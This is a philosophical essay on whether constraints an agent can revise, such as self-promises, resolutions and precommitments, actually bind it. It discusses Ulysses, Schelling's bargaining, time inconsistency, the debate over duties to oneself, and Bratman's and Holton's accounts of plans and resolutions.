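# Whether constraints an agent can revise are commitments

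## What it means for an agent to bind itself

Self-binding is doing something now to limit what one will do later. People bind themselves with diets, savings plans and promises, and institutions try to do it with charters and statutes. Take a woman who decides on Sunday not to drink until Friday. Nobody else knows about the rule, and on Wednesday evening she can cancel it simply by deciding to. If she keeps it, did Sunday's decision constrain her, or did she just decide on Wednesday not to drink? Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought that a person who can release himself is not bound. Others reply that a rule can constrain its maker even though she can change it, because she would lose something by changing it, or the change takes time or needs another person's consent, or she has her own reasons to stand by it.

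A constraint is anything that someone adopts or imposes at one time to limit what an agent does later. Revision means removing, suspending, overriding or rewriting a constraint before it has limited the later action. A commitment is a constraint that affects the later choice when the agent would otherwise choose differently. This last condition matters because if the woman doesn't want a drink on Wednesday, she will keep her rule whether or not it has any force, so her keeping it doesn't show that the rule is a commitment.

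### Ulysses and his crew

The standard example of an agent binding itself comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (translated by A. T. Murray, 1919). The goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. She tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to hear the song himself, to have the men tie him to the mast. If he begs them to let him go, they must add more rope. Ulysses explains all this to the crew in advance. When he hears the song, he wants to go and signals to the men to free him, but two of them tie him tighter. The crew untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

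The ropes kept Ulysses from leaving the mast, but his crew had their hands free and could have released him at any moment, as they eventually did. The constraint could therefore be revised throughout, and it held because the crew did not revise it. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Homer's crew side with the earlier one, who had told them what the later one would ask for and how to respond. That gives them a reason to discount the plea, but it does not by itself show that the man at the mast is wrong, as the bones of the Sirens' earlier victims do.

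Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, points out in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that Ulysses bound himself and also put wax in the rowers' ears. He was therefore partly responsible for the crew's steadiness. If they had heard the song, their power to untie him would have been much less useful to him.

### Bargainers, consumers and a definition

Economists took up self-binding in the mid-1950s, in two papers on different problems. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) asked how anyone wins a negotiation when each side knows that the other would rather concede than lose the deal. He argued that a bargainer can gain by a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If he simply says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. He can instead make an enforceable bet with a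 third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000, so he would rather walk away, and the seller, who can see the bet, knows this. The buyer wins by making one of his own options worse. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he came up with the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations watching people use it.

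In the other paper, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) treats one's own later self as the opponent. He imagines a person who makes the best plan for spending a fixed stock of money over time and remains free to reconsider it. Strotz argues that he generally won't follow the plan, even if his circumstances and desires turn out just as he expected. A person who doesn't foresee this becomes a spendthrift. A person who does can precommit by removing a later option or making it less attractive. Strotz took his university salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though this lost him interest. The alternative is what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means giving up the ideal plan and choosing the best one that one will actually follow.

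Elster later drew a definition from the Ulysses story. As Verbeek (2007) states it in *Rational Self-Commitment*, an agent commits herself when she acts at an earlier time so that her later options are a proper subset of what they would otherwise have been, with at least one removed and none added. Elster adds that binding herself must be easier and less burdensome than doing the preferred thing later without help. Verbeek gives the example of an office worker who wants to get home for dinner but whose way home passes a bar called the Sirens, where his friends will call him in. He satisfies the definition if he takes another street, but not if he merely decides to walk past, since the bar is then as open to him as before.

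Read strictly, the definition also excludes Schelling's buyer, who can still pay $17,000. Elster avoids this by describing options in more detail. A smoker who tells his friends that he is giving up can still smoke, but he can no longer smoke without sarcastic comments. Similarly, the buyer can no longer pay only $17,000. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou words it more broadly, saying that a person precommits by penalizing or eliminating alternatives. A constraint's revision cost is what the agent loses by revising it, in money, effort, time or standing.

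On Elster's definition, the private rule the woman made on Sunday doesn't commit her unless breaking it would leave her worse off, because otherwise her options on Wednesday are the same as they would have been without it. Verbeek objects that this gives no weight to the decision itself. When his Ulysses walks past the bar, we think it sensible partly because he had decided to go home, and Elster's definition doesn't account for that reason. Andreou also suspects that giving something up to precommit is needlessly roundabout if a rational agent can resolve on a course and stick to it. The broader sense of commitment, a constraint that makes a difference to the later choice, leaves open both that a decision has weight of its own and that a rational agent can simply stick to it.

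### Ten now or fifteen later

Precommitment is useful only if the agent expects to choose differently later. An agent's choice can change even without new information. Suppose an agent gives full value to whatever is immediate and half value to everything else, however distant, and can have either 10 at time 1 or 15 at time 2. Before time 1, it values the 10 at 5 and the 15 at 7.5, so it prefers to wait for the 15. At time 1, the 10 is immediate and gets its full value, so the agent prefers to take it.

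| When the agent compares | 10 at time 1 | 15 at time 2 | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 5 | 7.5 | Wait for the 15 |
| Time 1 | 10 | 7.5 | Take the 10 |

At time 0 both rewards are in the future, so the agent halves both and plans to wait for the 15. At time 1 the 10 is immediate and counts in full, while the 15 is still in the future and counts for half, so the agent takes the 10. This is time inconsistency, which means that a plan that was best when the agent made it is no longer best by the agent's own standard when it is time to act.

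Impatience alone does not produce the reversal. Suppose the agent chooses between 10 at time 1 and 15 at time 2, and multiplies value by 0.8 for every period of waiting. It compares 8 with 9.6 at time 0 and 10 with 12 at time 1, so it prefers to wait both times. With a factor of 0.5, it compares 5 with 3.75 and then 10 with 7.5, so it plans to take the 10 and does. Strotz proved that if the weight on a reward depends on how far off it is, plans survive reconsideration only when that weight is *k* to the power *t*, where *k* is a constant and *t* is the length of the wait. The relative weight of two dates is then the same at every earlier date from which the agent compares them.

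The economists Gul and Pesendorfer describe experiments in which people reverse in this way, preferring a smaller, earlier reward when it is immediate but the larger, later one when both are delayed. They fit this evidence with a model of self-control in which preferences stay consistent over time. So the halving rule is one account of the reversal, and it keeps the arithmetic simple.

An agent that foresees its own reversal may do worse still. Collins, in *Commitment*, applies the halving rule to a filmgoer who can see an OK film today (worth 6), a good one in a week (worth 10) or a great one in two weeks (worth 16). Today these count for 6, 5 and 8, so she would like to wait for the great film. But she knows that in a week the good film, then immediate, will count for 10 and the great one for only 8, so she would see the good film instead. Her choice today is therefore between the OK film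 at 6 and the good film at 5, and she sees the OK one. She could keep to her original plan by buying a ticket for the great film that she can neither return nor resell, but a ticket she could return at no cost would not help.

The first agent could manage with less than a ticket. If taking the 10 carried an immediate fine of anything over 2.5, waiting would be the better choice at time 1 as well, and both options would still be there. (If the fine fell due a period later, the agent would halve that too, and it would have to exceed 5.)

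### What "can revise" may mean

"Can" has at least four senses in the claim that an agent can revise its own rule, so an agent may be able to revise it in one sense but not in another.

An agent may have the physical power to revise a constraint without having permission to do so. Ulysses at the mast had no power to free himself, but his crew could have untied him, and the woman with the bottle in the kitchen also has the power to act. Schelling imagines a buyer acting for a company whose board has authorized him to pay no more than $16,000. He can write a larger figure on the offer, but he has no right to. The crew were similarly forbidden to untie Ulysses, though he had given that order himself and was now asking them to break it.

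An agent can also be bound by the cost of breaking a constraint. The buyer with the bet has the power and the right to pay $17,000, and he may well have the money, but paying isn't worth it to him. That is a weaker obstacle than being unable to pay, because it depends on the stakes. If the house were worth $25,000 to him, he could pay $17,000, forfeit the $5,000 and still come out $3,000 ahead.

Finally, an agent may be unable to act in time. In Schelling's example, the board could raise the limit whenever it met, but its constitution does not allow it to meet again for several months. He makes the same point about American negotiators when Congress has fixed their position by law and will not reconvene before the talks end. A notice period would also help the agent choosing between 10 and 15. To take the 10, it would have to give notice one period earlier, at time 0, when it still prefers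 to wait. Savings accounts with withdrawal fees and delays use both cost and time to bind savers.

In each of these senses, someone else may also be able to revise the constraint, and may be open to offers. Schelling saw this problem in his own example, in which a buyer bets a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000 for a house. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet then only moves the negotiation to the third party. Schelling's remedies are to bet with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation costs too much, or to bet with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

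### Two meanings of deferral

Strotz describes one form of postponing a decision, the "mañana effect", in which we want to do an unpleasant thing at some point but put it off each day until tomorrow. He notes that many resolutions begin "I resolve, starting next . . .", and that the United States Army used to offer volunteers a furlough starting the day they enlisted, which suited men who wanted to join the army, but not immediately.

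Deferral can also mean leaving the choice to one's later judgment. People often do this openly and sensibly, as in Verbeek's example of someone who plans to attend a conference but waits until that day to decide what to wear and what to have for breakfast. But an agent can also announce a rule and then, when the moment arrives, decide afresh what seems best and do that, regardless of what it announced.

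This is the sense of deferral at issue with revisable rules. The woman decided at once on Sunday and named a day, but if Hobbes is right, she still left Wednesday's choice to be made on Wednesday. If so, deciding promptly and firmly is no evidence against deferral in this sense, and anyone who relies on such a rule is relying on what its maker will think later.

Leaving a decision to one's later judgment need not be a mistake. Verbeek describes Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls yucky but can see from slightly older boys that he will soon feel differently. Mark has no reason to distrust his future judgment, so he should make no decision now, whereas the office worker has some reason to doubt how well he will judge once his friends are calling. Strotz thinks uncertainty explains why people don't precommit more often. They don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will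 have, and they will give something up to keep their options open. The objection to a revisable rule is therefore that it adds nothing to the later judgment, even if that judgment is excellent.

### Why capable agents may find revision cheaper

How much a constraint obstructs revision depends on the abilities of the agent it is meant to hold. A stronger agent may break the rope, a more persuasive one may talk the board into meeting early, a richer one can pay the forfeit, and a faster one can act before the deadline. A constraint can also fail abruptly as an agent's abilities grow. In the 10-or-15 case, an immediate fine of 3 is enough because it reduces the value of taking the 10 to 7, which is less than the 7.5 from waiting. An agent that finds a way to avoid a third of the fine will take the 10, since it keeps 8 after paying 2.

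Schelling thought that intelligence, money and strength are often disadvantages in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator finds it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man, and a government too weak to collect taxes may receive aid that a stronger one would not.

A more skilled agent can also bind itself more effectively, so whether a constraint holds depends on how able the agent is when it revises compared with when it bound itself. *Ulysses’ will* treats the use of external constraints as a sequential game in which the players are the same self at different times, each with limited control over the structure of the game. If the later self has gained money, skill or influence, it faces a constraint chosen by a less able self, which may have had no idea what its successor would be able to do.

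However, an agent that deals with many others may badly damage its reputation by removing a constraint, even one that is easy to remove, if the others are watching. In Schelling's example, a union with many other negotiations under way can convincingly stake its reputation on a wage demand, while a management that has only one plant and deals with one union cannot.

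## A promise made to oneself

Someone who makes a promise only to himself has no reputation to lose by breaking it, because nobody else is watching. There is usually no penalty or delay either, and he needs only his own permission to get out of it. This makes it about the clearest case of a constraint that an agent can revise, and philosophers have an old argument that it binds nobody.

### Hobbes, Kant and Singer

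In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that a sovereign, meaning a king or a ruling assembly, is not subject to the civil laws. The sovereign can make and repeal laws, so he can free himself from any law that troubles him by repealing it. Hobbes concludes that the sovereign was free even before the repeal, because "he is free, that can be free when he will". He then extends the point to everyone, reasoning that whoever can bind can also release, so a person who is bound only to himself is not bound.

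Rousseau also held that nobody is bound by commitments to himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, he thought a citizen can still owe duties to the sovereign people, because each citizen is only a part of it, but that the people as a whole cannot owe itself anything.

Kant's version, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), is about moral duty. Whoever imposes an obligation can release the person under it. If they are the same person, he can always release himself, so the duty does not bind him, and a duty that does not bind is a contradiction. Kant nevertheless believed in duties to oneself. He thought the contradiction arises only if the "I" that imposes the duty and the "I" under it are the same in every sense, and he distinguished a person as a rational being from the same person as a part of nature.

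Most of the modern debate starts from *On Duties to Oneself* (1959) by the American philosopher Marcus Singer. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets it out, has three premises:

1. When A has a duty to B, B has a right against A.
2. When B has a right against A, B can give it up and so release A.
3. No one can release himself from an obligation.

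Suppose that A has a duty to himself, so that A and B are the same person. By the first premise, A has a right against himself. By the second, he can give up that right and so release himself from the duty, but by the third, he can't release himself. This is a contradiction, so there are no duties to oneself. And if every genuine promise creates a duty to the person who receives it, nobody can genuinely promise himself anything.

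The first two premises are easy to accept for promises and debts. If a friend owes you $5, you have a right to the money and you can tell him to forget it. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Singer hardly defends. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, finds only an assertion that this is essential to obligations and an analogy to self-promises, which Singer assumes are impossible. The premise probably sounds right because most obligations that come to mind are debts to other people, and a borrower can't cancel his own debt. But that doesn't settle whether he could cancel it if he were also the lender. To show that he couldn't, Singer needs something like Hobbes's principle that whoever can be free at will is already free, which would mean that a duty someone could end whenever he liked was never a duty.

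### No smoking until Sunday

Suppose that on Monday a man promises himself not to smoke until Sunday. On Tuesday he doesn't feel like smoking and barely thinks about the promise. On Thursday a friend offers him a cigarette and he wants it. If Hobbes's principle is right, the promise doesn't bind him on either day, since he could release himself from it at any moment.

Someone who can release himself from an obligation still seems to be bound by it until he does. G. A. Cohen made this point in a 1996 reply to Hobbes, arguing that a sovereign who can repeal a law is bound by it until he repeals it. (Cohen thought the power to repeal the law does mean that the sovereign can't complain about being unfree.) Muñoz gives the example of a student who can drop a course by signing a form but is obliged to attend until she signs it. Habib (2009), in *Promises to the Self*, points out that most churches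 have duties that fall only on the clergy and also allow clergy to leave the priesthood. A priest still has these duties until he resigns.

Muñoz also shows that Hobbes's principle is not a truth of logic. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, it can be written as

◊◊p → ◊p

where ◊ means "it is permissible that". In words, if it is permissible to make something permissible, then it is permissible already. Muñoz imagines a state that bans birthday cakes but lets people petition for an exception. A citizen may petition, and once she has her exception she may bake. If she hasn't petitioned, she may not bake, although she was free to petition all along. So the left side of the formula is true, the right side is false, and the principle fails.

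But in all of these examples the person has to take a step before he is free. The student signs a form, the priest resigns and the baker petitions. Each of them could skip the step, do the forbidden thing anyway and be in the wrong. It is hard to say what the step would be for the smoker on Thursday. If deciding to smoke is enough to release him, the promise binds him only until he decides to smoke, and until then he wasn't going to smoke anyway.

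Muñoz accepts that something can bind a person who is able to release himself. He mentions ropes that would fall off at the slightest movement, and a locked door that would unlock if anyone tried to go through it. The prisoner is tied up and locked in until he tries to leave. That is enough to refute Hobbes's principle that anyone who can release himself is not bound, but such restraints wouldn't stop the prisoner from leaving. To count as a commitment, the smoker's promise has to make a difference on Thursday, when he wants the cigarette. Hobbes is wrong that the smoker isn't bound on Tuesday, but he is nearly right about Thursday unless it takes more than a decision to smoke to release the man.

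### Promises as mere resolve

One reply is to accept the conclusion, as Singer does. He thinks that people who say they have promised themselves something are only expressing a "settled determination" to do it. When they say they owe it to themselves, he takes them to mean that they have every right to do it and would be foolish not to. On this reading, the smoker has made a resolution but has no duty to himself to keep it. Singer's three premises don't address whether a resolution has any authority of its own.

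The obvious objection to Singer is that some debts to oneself are literal, but two cases Habib describes don't seem to weaken Singer's argument much. In one, the paymaster of an army battalion owes herself her own pay just as she owes another soldier his. It is more natural to say that the army owes her the money. In the other, a sales manager promises her team, herself included, that she will give $100 to next week's top seller. She made that promise to other people as well as to herself.

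The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, by Muñoz, has a better objection. On Singer's first premise, duties to oneself come with rights against oneself. So if talk of the duties is only an exaggerated way of saying what one ought to do, people should be just as happy to exaggerate about the rights, but nobody does. This is a gap in Singer's account of how people talk, although he could be wrong about that and still be right that the smoker owes himself nothing.

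### Duties that nobody can waive

Most philosophers who defend duties to oneself agree with Singer that self-release is impossible, but deny that these duties come with a power of release. Kantians distinguish juridical duties from non-juridical ones. A juridical duty, such as a debt, concerns outward acts, and the creditor can demand payment, sue for it or cancel it. A non-juridical duty is a duty to care about the right things for the right reasons, and nobody can cancel it. If I have a duty to love my neighbours because they matter, they can't release me from it, since they can't stop mattering at will. Kantians count duties to oneself as non-juridical. Alison Hills, for example, defends a duty to promote one's own well-being that one cannot waive.

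Muñoz objects that duties of this kind are hardly duties. Nobody may force a person to look after himself from a good motive, or demand it of him as a lender demands money, so these duties are closer to moral advice. Moreover, Hills herself agrees with Singer that self-promises don't bind. The smoker may well have an unwaivable duty to protect his health, but if so, he had it before he made any promise, and the promise added nothing to it.

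Paul Schofield tries to find a duty to oneself that binds in the way a duty to another person does. He thinks a person occupies different perspectives at different times, where a perspective is roughly the wants, feelings and interests the person has at that time. A smoker could legitimately demand, from the perspective he will have at sixty with lung cancer, that he not smoke now. He can't waive that demand today because he doesn't yet occupy that perspective. But he is the same person at both times, so he owes the duty to himself.

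Denying that people can consent for their later selves would rule out a lot of sensible behaviour. Muñoz considers a patient who agrees to have his wisdom teeth out, which will leave him groggy and uncomfortable for a while but spare him worse pain later. On that view, the patient wrongs his later self, just as he would wrong a stranger by having the stranger's teeth pulled without consent for the stranger's own good.

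Schofield answers that he has not said how demanding these duties are. Baehni (2023), in *Review of Schofield (2021)*, also notes that Schofield sets out to show that duties to oneself are possible, not what they require. Schaab argues in *Binding Oneself* that Schofield can't remain neutral on how demanding they are. We generally may not perform surgery on one person to spare other people greater suffering. If a person may do this to his own later self, his duties to that self must be much weaker than his duties to others. Schofield compares the two kinds of duty so closely that he owes an explanation of the difference.

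Schaab has two more objections. First, a choice can change what the later self cares about, as well as affect that self. He imagines that if he works on his paper instead of playing video games, he will get tired of the paper and stop caring about the deadline. The later self who minds about the deadline will then exist only if he plays, so it is odd to say that he owes it to that self to work. Second, release would come too late. The smoker's forgiving himself at sixty doesn't make it permissible for him to have smoked decades earlier.

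There is also a mismatch with promising, because the man who promised not to smoke was Monday's self, not the patient of sixty. The Prindle Institute (2019), an ethics centre, describes a view that fits promises better, on which someone who breaks a resolution breaks a promise to his past self. Monday's self is no longer around to release him, so a craving on Thursday would not free the man from his promise. The drawback is that he would still be bound even if he had learned a good reason to change his mind since Monday.

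### Bound until released

The third reply is that people can release themselves from a self-promise but are bound until they do. Rosati (2011), in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, compares self-promises with ordinary ones. If I promise you something, you can release me whenever you like, but I'm bound until you do. Rosati thinks we should say the same of a promise to oneself. Habib goes further. According to the Prindle Institute, he takes the power to release oneself as evidence that promises have normative force, presumably because there has to be something to be released from.

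Others try to explain where the force of a self-promise comes from. Dannenberg (2015), in *Promising Ourselves, Promising Others*, borrows Nietzsche's idea of a "memory of the will" and describes self-promising as an activity of the will that preserves and protects one's values. He thinks that a sincere promise to someone else requires the same activity, so making one also involves making a promise to oneself. If he is right, it is hard to dismiss self-promises without casting doubt on ordinary ones. Rosati ties the importance of self-promises to autonomy, meaning effective authority over oneself, which the smoker puts at risk when he makes his promise.

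The comparison with ordinary promises has a weak point. When I promise you something, only you can release me, and you may refuse. A smoker who has promised himself to quit has to persuade only himself, and he already wants the cigarette. Rosati thinks the real difficulty for self-promises is distinguishing a person who has released himself from one who has broken his promise, though she believes this difficulty can be met.

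### Breaking and waiving

Breaking a duty means acting against it while it is in force, whereas waiving a duty ends it, so the same act no longer breaks it. When a promise involves two people, it is usually easy to tell which has happened. If the smoker had promised his sister and then smoked without asking her, he would have broken his promise, even if she would gladly have let him off. If he had phoned her first and she had agreed, he would have done nothing wrong.

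A person who has a right against himself may waive it just by deciding to act. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt, in *Wronging Oneself*, argue that we have the same basic rights against ourselves as against anyone else, and that we normally waive them when we make decisions. Pinching my own arm is like pinching a friend who has agreed to it. This explains why people don't constantly wrong themselves, but it also makes it hard for the smoker to wrong himself on purpose, since deciding to smoke would normally waive his right.

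Muñoz accepts that an easily waived duty to oneself gives no reason to comply with it. Such a duty not to drink poison counts only against drinking poison without waiving the duty. He relies on a principle he calls Stability, which he traces to Thomas Nagel. Under this principle, the force of a reason not to do something can't depend on one's not doing it. A duty that disappears as soon as one decides to act against it doesn't meet this condition.

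He thinks some duties to other people fail it too. Suppose he has promised to drive a friend home from the airport and knows she will happily make her own way if he asks. He owes her the lift, but he thinks the promise only gives him a reason not to back out without calling her. He argues that if this duty is real, duties to oneself can be real too.

Schaab replies that the airport case doesn't fit. The duty to give the lift goes away if Muñoz asks and the friend agrees, but not if Muñoz just stays at home. So the duty doesn't depend on his complying with it, and it passes the test. This seems right, but it is a problem for the smoker, because Muñoz has to ask someone else to release him and the smoker has nobody to ask.

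Nobody, not even Muñoz, thinks that merely wanting to be free of a duty to oneself is enough to waive it. The smoker can want a cigarette all afternoon without releasing himself. The disagreement is about whether choosing to smoke is enough. Kanygina (2021), in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence*, argues that a release must be autonomous to have any effect. On her view, a leading scientist who injects herself with an experimental drug after deciding, on reflection, that a possible breakthrough is worth the risk to her health has released herself from her duty not to harm herself, while a medical student who does it to show off has not. In another of her cases, Linda, a diabetic who knows the risks, asks herself what harm there is in a piece of cake or two, eats it, and later feels guilty. Kanygina thinks that Linda's guilt is appropriate.

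Schaab sets a different condition for release. He thinks that people owe duties to themselves in particular roles, such as philosopher or athlete, and that they must release themselves in the same role. Someone who owes it to himself as a philosopher to work on a paper can't get out of it just because he feels like playing video games, since he doesn't have that desire as a philosopher. But someone who promised himself to save up for a laptop and then got a pay rise could release himself without any trickery.

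If either condition is correct, the smoker can break his promise, and he does so if he takes the cigarette on impulse and tells himself that one won't hurt. But neither condition makes it harder for him to take it, because he alone decides on Thursday whether he has reflected enough, and he wants to smoke while he is deciding. He might decide wrongly and have good reason to feel guilty on Friday, which is enough for him to have a duty, though the duty may not change what he does.

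### Handcuffs and keys

In a 2021 reply to an earlier paper by Schaab, Schofield compares someone who owes waivable duties to herself with a detainee who has the keys to her own handcuffs and so can choose whether to stay in them. He allows that she may be constrained in some sense, but he thinks her position is very different from that of someone without keys, and he sees no reason to call waivable duties to oneself duties at all.

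Schaab agrees with part of this, but unlike Muñoz, he thinks that a duty must give the person who has it a reason to comply, because we blame people for violating their duties and it makes no sense to blame someone who had sufficient reason to do what he did. His example is Francis, a painter who destroys his masterpiece after his older brother ridicules it, and who later blames himself. If Francis released himself from his duty simply by destroying the painting, it is hard to see what he is blaming himself for.

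Schaab disagrees that waivable duties fail to give reasons. He doubts that the detainee has the keys, because on his account and Kanygina's, an attempted release often fails. Even if she has them, he says, she is restrained until she uses them. Schofield has shown that her position differs from that of other detainees, but not that this difference stops a duty from binding.

Schaab then offers a positive argument, which begins with a case that Schofield accepts and changes it one step at a time:

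- A man wants to play video games now, but his future self will wish that he had worked on his paper. Only the future self could release him, and the two can't communicate. Schofield thinks that this man is bound.
- The future self can travel back in time and release him. This shouldn't weaken the duty, since people who owe things to each other can usually meet.
- The future self can release him by telepathy instead, so that the release is a mental act of which the man is directly aware.
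- The two perspectives belong to the man at the same time, one as a gamer and the other as a philosopher, and only the philosopher can release him.

Schaab sees nothing in these steps that would stop the duty from binding. So if the man in the first case is bound, the man in the last case is too, even though he could release himself today.

The argument works only against people who accept the first case, and Schaab himself has given several reasons to doubt Schofield's account of it. The last step is also more questionable than the others. A future self who sends a telepathic message has lived with the missed deadline, whereas the man in the last case goes back and forth between gamer and philosopher in a single evening and could easily talk himself into thinking that the philosopher had agreed. Schaab can reasonably say that such a release would be invalid and that the man would have violated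 his duty, but the man still wouldn't have written the paper.

### From duties to constraints

Singer's premises concern duties, rights and release, and they don't imply that a promise to oneself has no effect on what one does. Schelling's house buyer owes himself nothing, and his bet works because he would lose $5,000. Conversely, if Muñoz is right, someone can have a real duty that never gives him a reason to do anything.

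The smoker's promise might help him even if Singer is right that it creates no duty. Thomas Hill and Rosati both describe people who stake their self-respect on a promise to themselves so that they will keep it. If the man then smoked on Thursday, he would lose some self-respect, which is a revision cost, though a soft one. Kyle Fruh makes the related point that releasing oneself from a promise can be easy and still reveal a lack of "moral fiber". If the smoker cares about that, he has a motive to refuse the cigarette. If he doesn't, it is not clear that he would be moved by learning that Rosati is right and he does owe it to himself to keep the promise.

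The problem about Thursday does carry over to other constraints. If an agent can revise a constraint just by deciding to do what it forbids, the constraint disappears when it is needed, whether or not anyone calls it a duty. But if revising it takes a separate step, such as the student's form or the vote a legislature must hold to repeal its own law, the agent can want to do the forbidden thing and be entitled to change the rule, yet still not be free to act until it has taken that step.

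## A resolution one could drop

Singer thought that a promise to oneself is only a firm resolution, which leaves open whether a resolution has any authority of its own. A resolution is an intention someone forms to withstand a change of mind he expects. He owes it to nobody, and he can drop it whenever he likes. Still, if a man resolves to go straight home and then spends the evening in a bar, most people would say he has been inconsistent, which they wouldn't say if he had made no resolution.

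### Walking past the Sirens

Verbeek's office worker wants his dinner and a good night's sleep, so he decides that when his friends call him from the bar, he will wave and walk on. Why is it rational for him to do that when they call?

If he will still want to go home when they call, he has no need to decide beforehand. If he will think he ought to go home but lack the willpower, it is hard to see how a decision alone would supply it. Verbeek considers a different case, in which the man expects to change his mind while remaining perfectly rational. When his friends call, he will think an evening with them better than dinner and sleep. On the usual theory of rational choice, he should then go in, because that is what he will most prefer.

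Elster, who defines self-binding as removing one's own later options, accepts this. He holds that a person prefers one thing to another if and only if he chooses it when offered both, so nobody can choose against his own preference. A man who will prefer the bar will therefore go in, whatever he decided at the office, unless he puts an obstacle in his own way. He could take another street, leave a large sum with a friend who may keep it if he goes in, or try hypnotherapy.

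Elster's conclusion depends heavily on his definition of preference. Verbeek sides with the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that preferring something is different from choosing it. If a preference is a judgment that one option is better, the man can judge that the bar is better and still walk past. This doesn't settle whether walking past would be rational.

The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro thinks that the decision itself can have the same effect as Elster's side street. On his view, as Verbeek reports it, once the man has genuinely decided to go home, he can no longer go into the bar, and his new preference is only a wish. This explains why he gets home, and it does not require that anyone ever choose against his preferences.

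Verbeek objects that Shapiro has explained why the man can't go in, not why he shouldn't. If Shapiro were right, anyone could cure weakness of will just by deciding properly. The man would keep walking even if his friends' singing had made him completely irrational. If he did go in and drink all evening, Shapiro would have to say that he never really decided to go home, and so did nothing inconsistent. Shapiro's account is also of little use for defending revisable constraints, because it makes the decision effective by denying that the man can revise it.

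Verbeek's own answer comes from the American philosopher Michael Bratman. The man can change his mind and go in, but doing so would be irrational, because he has a plan and no good reason to reconsider it.

### How a plan resists reconsideration

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding everything at the last moment. Deliberation takes time and effort, so people often can't do it well when they have to act. They also need to coordinate with others and with themselves. Bratman's example is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he intends to catch it, he has to find a way to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine, because he also plans to meet an old friend then, so he only needs to compare a cab with the bus. His plans narrow the options he has to weigh, which they couldn't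 do if he kept reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday.

People normally leave their plans alone, mostly out of habit. Some discoveries oblige them to reconsider. A traveller who learns that his flight is cancelled has to think again, because nobody can rationally intend to do what he believes he can't do. Other discoveries, such as a further reason to go, give him no cause to reconsider. The difficult discoveries are those that count against the plan without ruling it out. Bratman imagines someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arriving that the tickets cost more than he thought, or who hears on the way about a string quartet he could go to instead.

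Bratman thinks it matters whether this person would change his mind if he reconsidered, and whether the gain would outweigh the time and trouble of reconsidering. Suppose the quartet would be worth $10 more to him than the play, but working out how to get there and fit it into his evening would take $15 worth of time and trouble. He does better to see the play, although he would have chosen the quartet if he hadn't already planned his evening. This is one way a plan can make a difference to someone who is free to revise it.

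An agent can't do this sum every time, since doing it would already be a way of reconsidering. Instead he relies on habits, which Bratman calls reasonable if they serve him well enough in the long run. This view faces an objection that J. J. C. Smart made to rule utilitarianism. If someone follows a rule only because following it has good results, it looks like superstition to keep following it when he can see that breaking it would have better results. Bratman largely accepts this objection. He holds that an agent must reconsider a plan when it is obvious to the agent that doing so would be worth it and he has no special reason to distrust his own judgment.

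The man outside the bar seems to be in this position. He finds it obvious that the bar would be better, and thinking it over would take only a few seconds. So his plan stands only if he has reason to distrust his own judgment, and Verbeek argues that he does. At the office the man suspects that his preferences outside the bar won't reflect what the two evenings are worth. He may be wrong, but the suspicion gives him a reason to decide early. Nothing that happens later is news to him, because he expected his friends to call and expected to want to join them. Verbeek concludes that the man has no reason to revise the plan and so isn't free to reconsider it. Verbeek thinks that even if the man's friends had surprised him, the pressure to answer them at once would be a reason to stick to his decision.

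This is a good argument that the man ought to walk past the bar. But he will act on it only if he still distrusts himself when he is standing outside, and by then he may feel sure that he was too cautious at the office.

### Revising and giving in

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks that temptation typically changes what people believe to be best as well as what they want. A smoker who has resolved to quit may come to think, when somebody offers her a cigarette, that one won't hurt. If she then reconsiders, she will probably decide to smoke, and given what she now believes, that decision will be sensible. So her resolution has to stop her from reconsidering. In his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton describes a resolution as a pair of intentions, in this case one not to smoke and another not to let anything deflect her from the first.

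Holton therefore separates weakness of will from acting against one's better judgment. *What in the world is weakness of will?* illustrates his view with a smoker who thinks she should stop but has never resolved to. She acts against her judgment, but she isn't weak-willed, because she has no resolution to violate. Conversely, someone who resolved to quit can show weakness of will by smoking, even if she now sincerely thinks smoking is best.

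People can also revise a resolution reasonably. Suppose the office worker learns on the way home that dinner is off, or that one of his friends in the bar has just lost his job and badly needs company. These reasons to go in are unrelated to the temptation he was guarding against. But if he goes in because the singing sounds cheerful, he is giving in, since he made the resolution because he expected it to.

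But people under temptation are good at finding respectable reasons. The man may well persuade himself that one of his friends looks a little low. Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, describes resolutions as a way of overcoming the rationalisations that temptation produces, but it isn't clear that resolutions are any safer from rationalisation than anything else. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) raises this objection to the pair of intentions. If a craving can change the smoker's mind about smoking, it can also change her mind about whether to let herself be deflected.

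Adding a second revisable intention doesn't make the first less revisable. Holton's best defence is that the smoker can keep her resolution without having to win an argument with herself. As long as she doesn't reopen the question, her belief that smoking is bad for her stays as it was. Avoiding a subject is probably easier for many people than thinking about it and staying firm. But that would be a fact about human psychology, and an agent that couldn't help reviewing its plans wouldn't benefit from it.

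### A million dollars for an intention

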